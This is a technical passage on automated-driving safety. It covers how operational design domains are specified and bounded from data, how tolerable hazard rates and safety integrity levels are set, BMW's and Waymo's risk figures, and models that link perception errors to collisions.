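Skoglund and colleagues catch a different kind of mistake, values outside a plausible range. They wrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a template in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The template gives each attribute a type, a permitted range and often a default. Lane width, for example, must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7. When they entered a speed limit of 31 in a template with a maximum of 30, Pkl rejected the file and reported the line containing the error. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever writes the specification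 has to choose left or right. Requiring a choice is sensible for any attribute that matters to safety, since a default can enter the specification without anyone having considered it.

Pkl can export the result as JSON or YAML for other tools, but it has no version management. The template also doesn't refer to the text of the taxonomy, so a person must check that each field still means what ISO intended. A common format would remove some of this translation. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025, with a single data model that tools can write as YAML, as a spreadsheet or in ASAM's language for test scenarios. People who share a format can still interpret its terms differently. At ASAM's 2026 seminar, Andreas Richter of Volkswagen said the industry still sometimes confuses the terms "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios", according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle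 International.

### Micro-ODDs and the rail specification

A wide ODD contains more situations than anyone can test. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, start with a micro-ODD, a part of the ODD small enough to test systematically, and propose to cover the rest with more micro-ODDs. Their example is a shunting locomotive that moves from one track to another in the Munich North yard, in sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Their railway taxonomy adds a fourth branch to the three in ISO's taxonomy, for operational conditions such as whether the locomotive is just moving or coupling to wagons.

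They also simplified the obstacles to cubes instead of listing people, animals and lost cargo. The cubes' edges ranged from 0.5 metres, the smallest object the locomotive must recognise, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. They simulated eight arrangements of track and obstacle, each with six cube sizes and once with no cube, for a total of 56 runs. On the track ahead, the lidar detector found the small cubes, became inconsistent at about 2 metres and missed the cubes of 2.5 and 3 metres. The default settings of the software that groups lidar points did not suit large objects. An ODD that set only a minimum obstacle size, on the assumption that larger objects are easier to detect, would have wrongly included cubes that the detector missed.

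Another failure came from the map, which described 1.5 kilometres of track with 27 points. On curves, the software misplaced the locomotive's path and stopped the locomotive for an obstacle on the neighbouring track. Map accuracy therefore belongs in the ODC of this function, although a list of weather and scenery conditions would not have included it. One run per combination is enough to expose such faults but not to estimate how often the detector fails.

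Railways also have their own ODD specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in Germany in 2025. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, the specification defines an ODD for an AI system or one of its features, sets out the steps of an ODD's lifecycle, and lists ten purposes for an ODD. One is to work out which sensors or data the system needs to recognise that it has reached a limit.

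Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give an example of an ODD for a component that inspects photographs of welds. Experts limited the brightness of the image, its rotation to 30° either way and the displacement of the part to 5 millimetres. These limits describe the image rather than the world, and software can measure them directly. They are harder to use for planning a journey. A dark image might result from dusk, a tunnel or a dirty lens, and an image of acceptable brightness might still hide a car in glare. A road or rail ODD probably needs both kinds of limit. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also warn that if conditions drift and the developers retrain the model, they must revise the ODD too, which is slow and expensive.

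### Polytopes and convex hulls

Limits on single attributes enclose a box. An author can cut off a corner of the box with a limit that combines attributes. For example, if *v* is speed in metres per second and *r* is rainfall in millimetres per hour, *v* + 2.2*r* ≤ 15 lowers the top speed steadily from 15 m/s in dry weather to 10.6 m/s at 2 mm/h. A set of such limits, written **A***x* ≤ **b** with one row for each limit, encloses a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points and so has no dents or holes. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider polytopes a good representation for ODDs that experts write. If the region has a dent or a gap, an author can combine several polytopes to describe it.

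A convex boundary drawn from data can include conditions that were never tested. The obvious way to enclose recorded points is their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If a team tests a detector only at noon and under street lights at midnight, the hull also covers every light level in between, including dusk, which the team never tested. Such gaps are hard to see when there are many attributes, and some combinations may be missing from the data because they are dangerous.

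### A boundary made of kernels

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) instead build the region outwards from individual records. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, rescaled so that different units are comparable. They set some records aside for calibration and merge any others that lie within the sensors' resolution of each other, so that an hour at a red light doesn't count as thousands of separate observations. The remaining points are the anchors.

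They then place a Gaussian kernel on each anchor *x*ᵢ, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single attribute, this local affinity is

αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²).

The width σᵢ depends on how close the other anchors are. If *d* is the distance to the nearest one, *m* the median of all such distances and *N* the number of anchors, then σᵢ² is approximately *m*² ln *N* · e^(−*d*/*m*). Anchors with close neighbours get wide kernels that bridge the gaps between them. An isolated anchor gets a narrow kernel, so one stray record adds little to the region. The combined affinity is

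α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*)),

which stays between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 where several kernels overlap.

Suppose test drives recorded rain at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 mm/h. The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, with a median of 1. The formula gives σ² ≈ 0.59 for the first four anchors and 0.03 for the one at 7. At 1.5 mm/h, the anchors at 1 and 2 each contribute a local affinity of 0.81, and those at 0 and 3 each contribute 0.15. The combined affinity is 1 − (0.19² × 0.85²), or about 0.97. At 5 mm/h, midway between the anchors at 3 and 7, the combined affinity is 0.03.

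The next step uses points that engineers know should be outside the boundary. Suppose they exclude 3.5 mm/h, where the affinity is 0.84, and require the affinity there to be at most 0.1. The algorithm finds the kernel that contributes most at that point, multiplies its variance σ² by a fixed factor, here one half, and repeats until the affinity is low enough. It shrinks the kernel at 3 mm/h four times and the kernel at 2 mm/h once, which lowers the affinity at 3.5 mm/h to 0.06. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends.

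Only then do they choose the threshold that separates inside from outside, using the calibration records and a false-exclusion budget ε. This budget is the largest acceptable chance that a new record from the same source will fall outside the boundary. With *n* calibration records in order of affinity, the threshold is the affinity of the record in position ε(*n* + 1), rounded down, counting from the lowest. With 99 records and a budget of 5%, it is the fifth-lowest. If that record has an affinity of 0.6, the result is:

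| Rain (mm/h) | Initial affinity | Affinity after shrinking | Inside the kernel boundary | Inside the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.03 | Below 0.001 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

Excluding 3.5 mm/h also lowered the affinity at 2.5 mm/h, a valid condition that a stricter threshold would have put outside the boundary. The known outside points also have to be dense enough, because the algorithm guarantees low affinity only at the points it receives.

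### Tests on known regions

Christensen and colleagues tested how well the method recovers a boundary by drawing 1,000 anchors from artificial regions of known shape and classifying 100,000 other points. They compared the method with standard one-class methods, which learn a region only from examples inside it. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of points placed inside the region that belong there, and recall is the share of points belonging inside that the method finds.

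| Region | Kernel boundary | Gaussian mixture | One-class support vector machine | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a corner cut off | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.817 | 0.901 |
| Two separate discs | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.482 |
| Banana | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.337 | 0.332 |
| Five-dimensional region | 0.856 | 0.882 | 0.868 | 0.632 |

The convex hull failed badly on the discs and the banana, as expected. But the Gaussian mixture, a long-established method that describes data as a sum of a few bell-shaped clusters, scored higher than the new method on all five regions. Christensen and colleagues defend their method for properties useful to an assessor, and do not claim that it estimates density better. The same anchors and outside points give the same boundary in any order, and engineers can force the boundary to exclude known bad points.

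The threshold matters more as the number of attributes grows. In the five-dimensional region, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly admitted 86% of outside points. In separate trials on three of the regions, calibrated thresholds excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. The rate of false exclusions was close to the budget, ranging from 9.85% to 10.35% for a budget of 10%.

The aviation tests used two experimental collision-avoidance functions, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. Neither is a perception component, but both have published operating ranges against which a boundary can be checked. Christensen and colleagues built the boundaries from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, respectively. With a 10% budget, more than 99% of the test points that the boundaries placed inside were within the published ranges. But the boundaries included only 59%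 and 46% of the points that belonged inside, because the records contained no states from large parts of those ranges. The 10% budget applies to future records from the same source, not to conditions spread across the whole ODD, so a boundary can meet it and still miss about half the ODD.

The published ranges form a plain box, so this comparison could not show the advantage of a boundary that follows dents and holes. Christensen and colleagues showed it in a further test, in which they removed the states where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from the removed region. The kernel boundary wrongly accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once they supplied examples from the region as known outside points.

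The method handles some attributes poorly because it measures distance between numbers. It treats compass angles of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they are only 2° apart. It also treats category codes as quantities. If motorways, rural roads and city streets were coded 1, 2 and 3, it would treat motorways as closer to rural roads than to city streets, although the categories have no such order.

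### Where data exist and where perception works

The record at 7 mm/h has an affinity of 1 whether the detector found every car on that drive or missed them all, because the calculation does not use the detector's output unless engineers use known failures as outside points. Christensen and colleagues say that unsafe conditions present in the data remain inside the boundary and that valid conditions absent from the data are excluded. A kernel boundary therefore marks the conditions for which a team has data. Staying within it is a reasonable precaution, since test results are weak evidence about conditions unlike any in the tests, but the detector may still be unreliable inside it.

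The false-exclusion budget limits how often the system rejects a condition that it should accept, which mainly affects how much of the time the vehicle can drive itself. Because it is a small probability backed by a proof, it is easy to mistake for a hazard bound, which would limit how often the detector errs dangerously in conditions that the system accepts. Tightening the budget can reduce safety, because cutting it from 5% to 1% lowers the threshold, which enlarges the accepted region and admits conditions further from any record. The false-exclusion guarantee also assumes that future records resemble the calibration records, so it no longer holds if the vehicle moves to a city with different weather.

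The missing information is an error rate for each part of the region. Suppose a team records 4,000 approaches to stopped cars in rain of up to 1 mm/h and 1,500 in rain of 1 to 3 mm/h. The detector reports the car too late in 2 of the approaches in lighter rain and 30 of those in heavier rain. Both bands are well inside the data boundary, but the observed failure rate is 0.05% in the lighter rain and 2% in the heavier rain. The pooled rate of 0.58% matches neither band and depends on how the team divided its test drives between them. In a town where half of all approaches take place in the heavier rain, the same detector would fail in about 1% of approaches overall.

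Each part of the region therefore needs its own count of tests and failures, and an estimate of how often the vehicle will encounter it. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD lists both as things its format should make measurable, under the performance of the system against the ODD and the exposure of attribute values. The parts cannot be arbitrarily small, because six attributes with four levels each already give 4,096 combinations, most of which would contain few tests or none. Parts that are too large mix conditions with very different error rates, so the result again depends on the mixture. A division is most useful where the error rate changes, so the weaknesses that subgroup searches find are a sensible guide to where to divide.

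Engineers can use these error rates to draw the boundary. A condition belongs inside if the experts' specification permits it, the data cover it and its error rate is low enough for the hazards involved. Rain at 7 mm/h has only one recorded drive, so it would have to stay outside until the team had tested it more.

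## Setting the tolerable hazard rate

To judge whether a detector's failure rate in heavier rain is low enough, someone has to decide how much harm to accept from the vehicle and how much of that harm may come from failing to brake for stopped cars. Tests of the detector cannot determine these limits. Developers usually set the total by comparing it with a risk people already live with. They then divide that total among hazards until they reach a figure they can compare with a component's test results.

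### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448 distinguishes between the acceptance criterion and the validation target. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the acceptance criterion defines the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and the validation target is a value used to argue that the criterion has been met. *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* describes the target as an amount of effort, in hours of operation or distance driven.

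Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give the example of a lane-keeping assistant. One failure every 1,000 hours may be an acceptable rate, since the driver can usually correct it, and this rate is the acceptance criterion. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets it, a team would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a failure, which is the validation target. A higher confidence level would raise the validation target without changing the acceptance criterion.

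A tolerable hazard rate is an acceptance criterion that sets a maximum rate for one hazard. The validation target for showing that a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is met would be about 30 million failure-free hours, so developers also need targets for simulation, test tracks and component tests. ISO 21448 permits qualitative criteria, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard heavily promotes quantitative ones. The standard's examples are four principles that differ in what the new risk is compared with.

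### Four principles for accepting risk

French rail engineers use the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good". A new system must carry no more total risk than a comparable existing one, because the public already accepts the existing system and a riskier replacement would be hard to justify. The word "overall" allows trade-offs, so a driverless metro may trap more passengers in its doors if a reduction in collisions offsets the added risk. GAMAB sets no absolute limit, so the successor to a dangerous system may be just as dangerous. The principle works best when the existing system has a known safety record. For obstacle detection on an open line, the existing system is a driver looking through the windscreen, and railways seldom learn of obstacles that a driver overlooked without consequence.

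British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means developers must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose an extra radar would halve a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year for ten years, it would save four lives. At €100 per car, the radar would cost €25 million per life saved, which a developer might call grossly disproportionate. At €10 per car, it would cost €2.5 million per life saved, close to the values that European governments use when they appraise road improvements. Whether the original death rate is acceptable therefore depends on the price of the radar. ALARP keeps pressure on developers to reduce risk as technology gets cheaper, but it gives them no fixed number to design for, and they supply most of the cost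 estimates.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) gives a fixed number. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, roughly 5 to 15 years old, which engineers put at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ per year, so that it makes little difference even to the people at lowest risk. Werling and colleagues convert this to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for someone who uses a vehicle 400 hours a year. For a delivery driver who drives 2,000 hours a year, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The choice of a twentieth is a convention, and the calculation suits passengers better than pedestrians, whose risk comes from every automated vehicle that passes them.

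A positive risk balance requires that switching the system on reduces harm on average compared with human drivers. It is hard to decide which drivers to use for the comparison. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) refers to a "competent human driver", whereas accident statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A vehicle can therefore be safer than the statistical average but less safe than a sober, attentive driver. The system may also injure different people from those it saves. If it protected many occupants but hit a few more pedestrians, the balance would still be positive.

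A talk previewed in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* objected that all four principles tolerate more incidents than mature safety-critical systems in cars have. At 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a rate that looks negligible to one driver, ten million cars each driven 400 hours a year would cause four deaths annually. The talk proposed "effectively no fleet incidents" as the reference instead. Four deaths a year may be worth accepting if human drivers would have caused forty in the same hours, but the manufacturer would still have to answer for those four as failures of its own product.

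### Safety integrity levels

Engineers often round a tolerable rate to a safety integrity level (SIL). Werling and colleagues reproduce the hourly rate bands for each level from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. European rail signalling standards use the same bands.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand, for functions that seldom have to act |
|---|---|---|
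| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of continuous operation. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which engineers have used for obstacle detection on trains, lies on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

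The safety integrity level (SIL) determines how strict the development process must be. No broadly accepted method exists for measuring software reliability statistically, as Werling and colleagues point out, so the standards prescribe design, review and testing practices that have worked on past projects. These practices reduce programming mistakes, but following them is weak evidence that a component will perceive correctly, because a team could follow every practice for SIL 4 and still train a detector that misses grey cars in spray. Developers therefore need to measure whether a perception component meets the required hourly rate, whatever level its software has reached.

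### From a rate of harm to a single approach

Two multiplications connect an accepted rate of harm to a component. The first is the conversion from failures per encounter to hazards per hour:

hazard rate = exposure × P(hazardous behaviour | scenario).

The second gives the rate of injury:

injury rate = hazard rate × P(collision | hazardous behaviour) × P(injury | collision).

These apply to short scenarios that the vehicle meets at some rate, such as approaching a stopped car. For a continuing situation, such as following a truck, exposure is the share of driving time spent in it, and a rate per hour replaces the probability of hazardous behaviour.

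In the running example, suppose the developers accept 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour from failing to brake for stopped cars, and that one such failure in ten leads to a severe injury. The tolerable hazard rate is then 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the car averages 54 km/h and approaches two stopped cars an hour, the same target has three forms:

| Unit | Calculation | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour | – | 10⁻⁷ |
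| Per kilometre | 10⁻⁷ ÷ 54 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Per approach | 10⁻⁷ ÷ 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The three rates are equivalent only at that speed and in that traffic. If the car averaged 27 km/h and met as many stopped cars per kilometre as before, its hazard rate per hour would halve, but each journey would take twice as long and be just as dangerous. In traffic with ten stopped cars an hour, meeting the hourly target would require a hazard probability of at most 10⁻⁸ per approach. Per-kilometre rates are better for comparing journeys, and per-approach rates for testing a detector.

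The developers cannot assign the whole allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the detector, because the planning software and the brakes can also fail. If they reserve a fifth for other causes, the detector may produce a dangerous sequence of misses in at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ of approaches.

Multiplying averages can understate the risk. Suppose half of all approaches are slow, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and a 2% chance that a failure causes an injury. The other half are fast, with a failure probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and an 18% chance that a failure causes an injury. The average failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the average chance of injury is 10%, so multiplying them gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per approach. Calculating each half separately and then averaging gives 8.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 64% more, because failures are more likely in fast approaches, where they are also more likely to cause injury. Werling and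 colleagues recommend using cautious estimates or dividing the scenario into smaller ones when one factor affects several of the probabilities.

### BMW's risk budget

Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. The paper's numbers are illustrative, not BMW's actual targets.

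The framework sets its target by a positive risk balance. In the example, accident statistics for 10⁹ hours of comparable human driving show 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. This gives human rates of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for any injury or death, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for severe injury or death, and 10⁻⁸ for death alone. The system's rate must be lower than the human rate in all three categories, by a safety factor greater than 1. Separate categories prevent a large fall in light injuries from hiding a rise in deaths. The framework excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so a fair comparison must exclude them from the human figures too.

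A tolerable hazard rate based on human crash rates depends on the operational design domain (ODD). If developers exclude difficult conditions, the system's risk falls, but human drivers may also crash less in the conditions that remain, which would make the target stricter.

Engineers next list hazard scenarios and reserve part of the total for each. They can accept a scenario's risk as it stands, change the product to avoid the scenario, or require the system to handle it. They might accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, which they estimate happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour of driving. Even if the system never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the severe injury rate is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate. They avoided the scenarios created by automatic lane changes by dropping the feature, because the required failure rate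 looked unattainable with the planned sensors.

The third case resembles the running example. The vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car must notice the obstruction and brake. This happens about once in 50 hours. Every failure leads to a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human total, the permitted failure probability is

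10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

Testing the complete system against this figure would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of ordinary driving. The design therefore combines camera, radar and lidar, so that engineers can test each against a less demanding figure.

The example also shows that integrity levels correspond only loosely to error rates. The permitted failure rate is 0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. ISO 26262 instead uses classes of exposure, severity and controllability to assign a level from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Under its tables, this hazard is ASIL B.

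To compare the design with the budget, engineers model each uncertain aspect of its performance as a random variable. For each sensor, the variable is the distance at which the sensor first locates the obstructing car accurately enough. Track tests show how that distance varies with the car's speed and the position of the obstruction, and fleet data show how often each combination occurs. A simulation then draws 100,000 combinations, calculates the collision speed and the chance of injury in each, and averages the results.

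The first design failed. The simulated probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together. Even the lower end of the interval was six times that rate. In the simulation, the car's speed mattered most. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it much less useful, and filtering the sensor signals less would have caused more unnecessary braking. Because obstructing cars mostly come from a congested neighbouring lane, the engineers left the detectors unchanged and limited how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in that lane.

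The interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵ covers only the simulation's random error, which more samples would reduce even without new information about the sensors. The framework accounts for limited test data separately, by treating a sensor that never failed in 1,000 trials as failing once in 1,002. Neither the interval nor this adjustment covers scenarios missing from the list. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list, and they rely on monitoring the cars in use to find missing scenarios.

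The shares are also provisional. If one scenario turns out safer than expected, engineers can give part of its allowance to another, as long as the total stays within the target.

### What Waymo's crash record says about a component

Statistics from vehicles in use can show whether a system has achieved a positive risk balance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

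| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human injury rate includes an upward correction because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The difference is strong evidence of a positive risk balance on the streets where Waymo drives. The comparison excludes freeways, includes hardly any snow and does not adjust for time of day. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

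Waymo's record shows 0.67 injury crashes of every kind per million miles, so injury crashes that began with a missed object cannot have been more frequent than that. The record does not show how often the detectors missed something, because a miss does not always lead to a crash. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, so a car that runs a red light and hits a Waymo adds to the total even if the Waymo's perception was perfect.

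Breaking the crashes down by type helps only slightly. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. The published total doesn't separate crashes where the Waymo hit a vehicle ahead from those where another driver hit it from behind, and only the first kind resembles the running example. The figures also combine many software versions, so they are weak evidence about a detector that Waymo retrained last month, or about the same detector in a car with fewer sensors. Waymo assesses separately, before deployment, whether a release is safe enough.

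### One average or a ceiling for each condition

The detector in the running example may fail in at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ of approaches. Suppose it performs as follows:

| Condition | Share of approaches | Failures per approach | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or light rain | 99% | 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All conditions | 100% | – | 3.99 × 10⁻⁸ |

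The detector meets the target on average, but in heavy rain it fails 75 times as often as the target allows and 300 times as often as in better weather. A separate ceiling of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each condition would rule out operation in heavy rain until the detector improved.

The case for an average is that it counts people hurt in all weathers, so developers can work where they will prevent the most harm. BMW's falling tree meets an average limit because it is very rare, even though the system fails every time. A ceiling on failures per encounter would make engineers work on that event when they might have prevented more frequent crashes. Excluding a condition can also increase harm. For example, handing the car back to human drivers in heavy rain makes the road more dangerous if they fail to brake more often than the detector does. Ceilings are also hard to verify. Demonstrating a failure rate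 of 4 × 10⁻⁸ in heavy rain would take about 75 million failure-free approaches in those conditions, and a fleet would need 7.5 billion approaches in all weathers to collect them.

The case for ceilings is that an average failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. If 3% of approaches were in heavy rain instead of 1%, the detector's average would be 10⁻⁷, two and a half times the target. If the failure rate in every condition is below the ceiling, the average is below it too, whatever the mix of conditions.

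Crash statistics also vary between places. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers. It counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police, and found that Waymo had 68% fewer overall, 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The increase in Austin may be chance because the sample was small, but the overall figure would still be a poor guide for someone in San Francisco.

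The choice also determines who bears the risk. With an average, the risk falls on people who are often in the rare condition, such as commuters in a wet region or pedestrians who walk home from night shifts. A passenger can decide not to travel in heavy rain, but the driver of the stopped car cannot choose whether the vehicle behind is automated. With ceilings, users lose the function in bad weather, and anyone whom a human driver then hits suffers a worse harm.

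Using both limits avoids the worst results of each. The developers could keep the average at 4 × 10⁻⁸ and add a ceiling ten times higher, 4 × 10⁻⁷, for every condition. Heavy rain would still be excluded, but demonstrating the ceiling would take a tenth of the evidence needed to demonstrate 4 × 10⁻⁸. The developers could justify an exception for a condition by showing that human drivers would do worse than the detector in it. However, the ceiling would protect only defined conditions, so its effectiveness would depend on how well the ODD had been divided.

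## Which sequences of perception errors cause a hazard

The detector in the running example must not cause the car to fail to brake in more than 4 × 10⁻⁸ of its approaches to a stopped car. To check that it meets this limit, engineers must know which sequences of misses would cause that failure. A single miss would not, because the planning software can compensate by braking at 1.01 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

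### What average scores leave out

Developers usually rate a detector by its recall, the share of real objects it finds, or by its mean average precision. Both scores ignore where an object is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. The paper scores each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required, and each false detection by the speed the vehicle would have lost. For three detection systems on two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because the method ignored lanes. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars scored as critical were not in the vehicle's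 path.

Recall and average precision also ignore how misses are spread over time. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) note in *MTBF Model for AVs* that one miss lasting 500 frames gives the same error rate as 100 misses of five frames each. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) found in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* that most of the video methods they tested took much longer to detect objects but kept nearly the same average precision.

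Average scores are still useful for choosing between detectors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that they correlate strongly with how well a simulated car drives using the detector. But a correlation across many detectors does not show how often a particular one will cause a crash.

Engineers sometimes set limits on perception errors over time by hand. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a demonstration emergency-braking system for pedestrians and requires its detector to miss a pedestrian in at most one image in 99% of five-image sequences. The other 1% have no limit, so ten of every 1,000 sequences may contain any number of misses. If eight of those ten came in a row and the detector missed the pedestrian in every image, the pedestrian would go undetected for four seconds, while the car travelled 78 metres at the system's top speed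 of 70 km/h. The developers adapted their thresholds from earlier publications. Deriving the limit from the vehicle's motion is safer.

### A simple braking model

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, identify the sequences of perception errors that cause a collision in a deliberately simple case. A car travels at constant speed along a straight road on which stationary objects sometimes appear. Each frame gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest object. As soon as one estimate falls below a threshold *c*, the car brakes fully until it stops. Stopping takes a distance *b*, shorter than *c*, so the detector has a buffer of *c* − *b* metres in which to report the object. The car hits the object only if every estimate in the buffer is above *c*, because the detector missed the object or overestimated its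 distance.

Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that frame *j* in the buffer fails in this way. All the frames cannot fail more often than the most reliable one does, so

P(collision) ≤ min *p*ⱼ.

This holds no matter how the errors in different frames are related. If the errors are independent, the probability is at least (min *p*ⱼ)^(*k*+1), where *k* is the number of frames certain to fall within the buffer. The exponent is *k*+1 because one more frame might fall within it. Because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat independence as the most favourable case an engineer may reasonably assume.

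The upper bound can prove that a system is safe. Suppose the target is at most one collision per 100,000 km. The system meets it if the road has fewer than one stationary object per 100 km and the detector fails on its best frame less than once in 1,000 approaches. The lower bound can prove that a system is unsafe. With a 15-metre buffer, a car travelling at 15 m/s captures ten frames. A detector that fails in half of them causes a collision in at least 0.5¹¹ of approaches, or about 1 in 2,000.

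For most detectors, the collision probability lies between the bounds. If each frame fails 1% of the time, the bounds are 10⁻²² and 10⁻². The upper bound alone guarantees the running example's target only if the most reliable frame fails at most once in 25 million approaches.

The model also assumes that false detections are harmless. Vaicenavicius and colleagues present the model as a teaching example and say that a real analysis would have to include unnecessary braking. For the stopped car, a more important simplification is that a single detection is enough, because the braking car never releases its brakes. Real planning software resumes driving if the obstacle disappears from the detector's output, so a car that has begun to brake can still crash.

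### How long the car can go without braking

MoSAFE, a method by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, covers this case. It starts with the vehicle's behaviour and leaves the detector until later. Engineers first model the scenario and the driving policy, the rule by which the software chooses how hard to brake. In their example, which supplied the figures for the running example, the car travels at 15 m/s and the stopped car is 117.5 metres ahead. The car should stop 5 metres short of it. At speed *v* and distance *d*, the braking it needs is

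*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − 5)).

If the braking needed is between 1 and 8 m/s², the policy applies it. If less than 1 m/s² is needed, the car may hold its speed or accelerate at 1 m/s² up to 15 m/s. If more than 8 m/s² is needed, the car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s². Without perception errors, the car brakes at a steady 1 m/s² and stops after 15 seconds.

The engineers then inject interruptions, during which the car behaves as if the road were clear. One run had two interruptions, of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. The first doubled the braking the car needed, to 2 m/s², and after the second the car hit the stopped car at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, stated without proof, that several interruptions can always be replaced by a single one of the same total length that causes a faster impact. They therefore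 need to search only for the shortest single interruption that leads to each impact speed.

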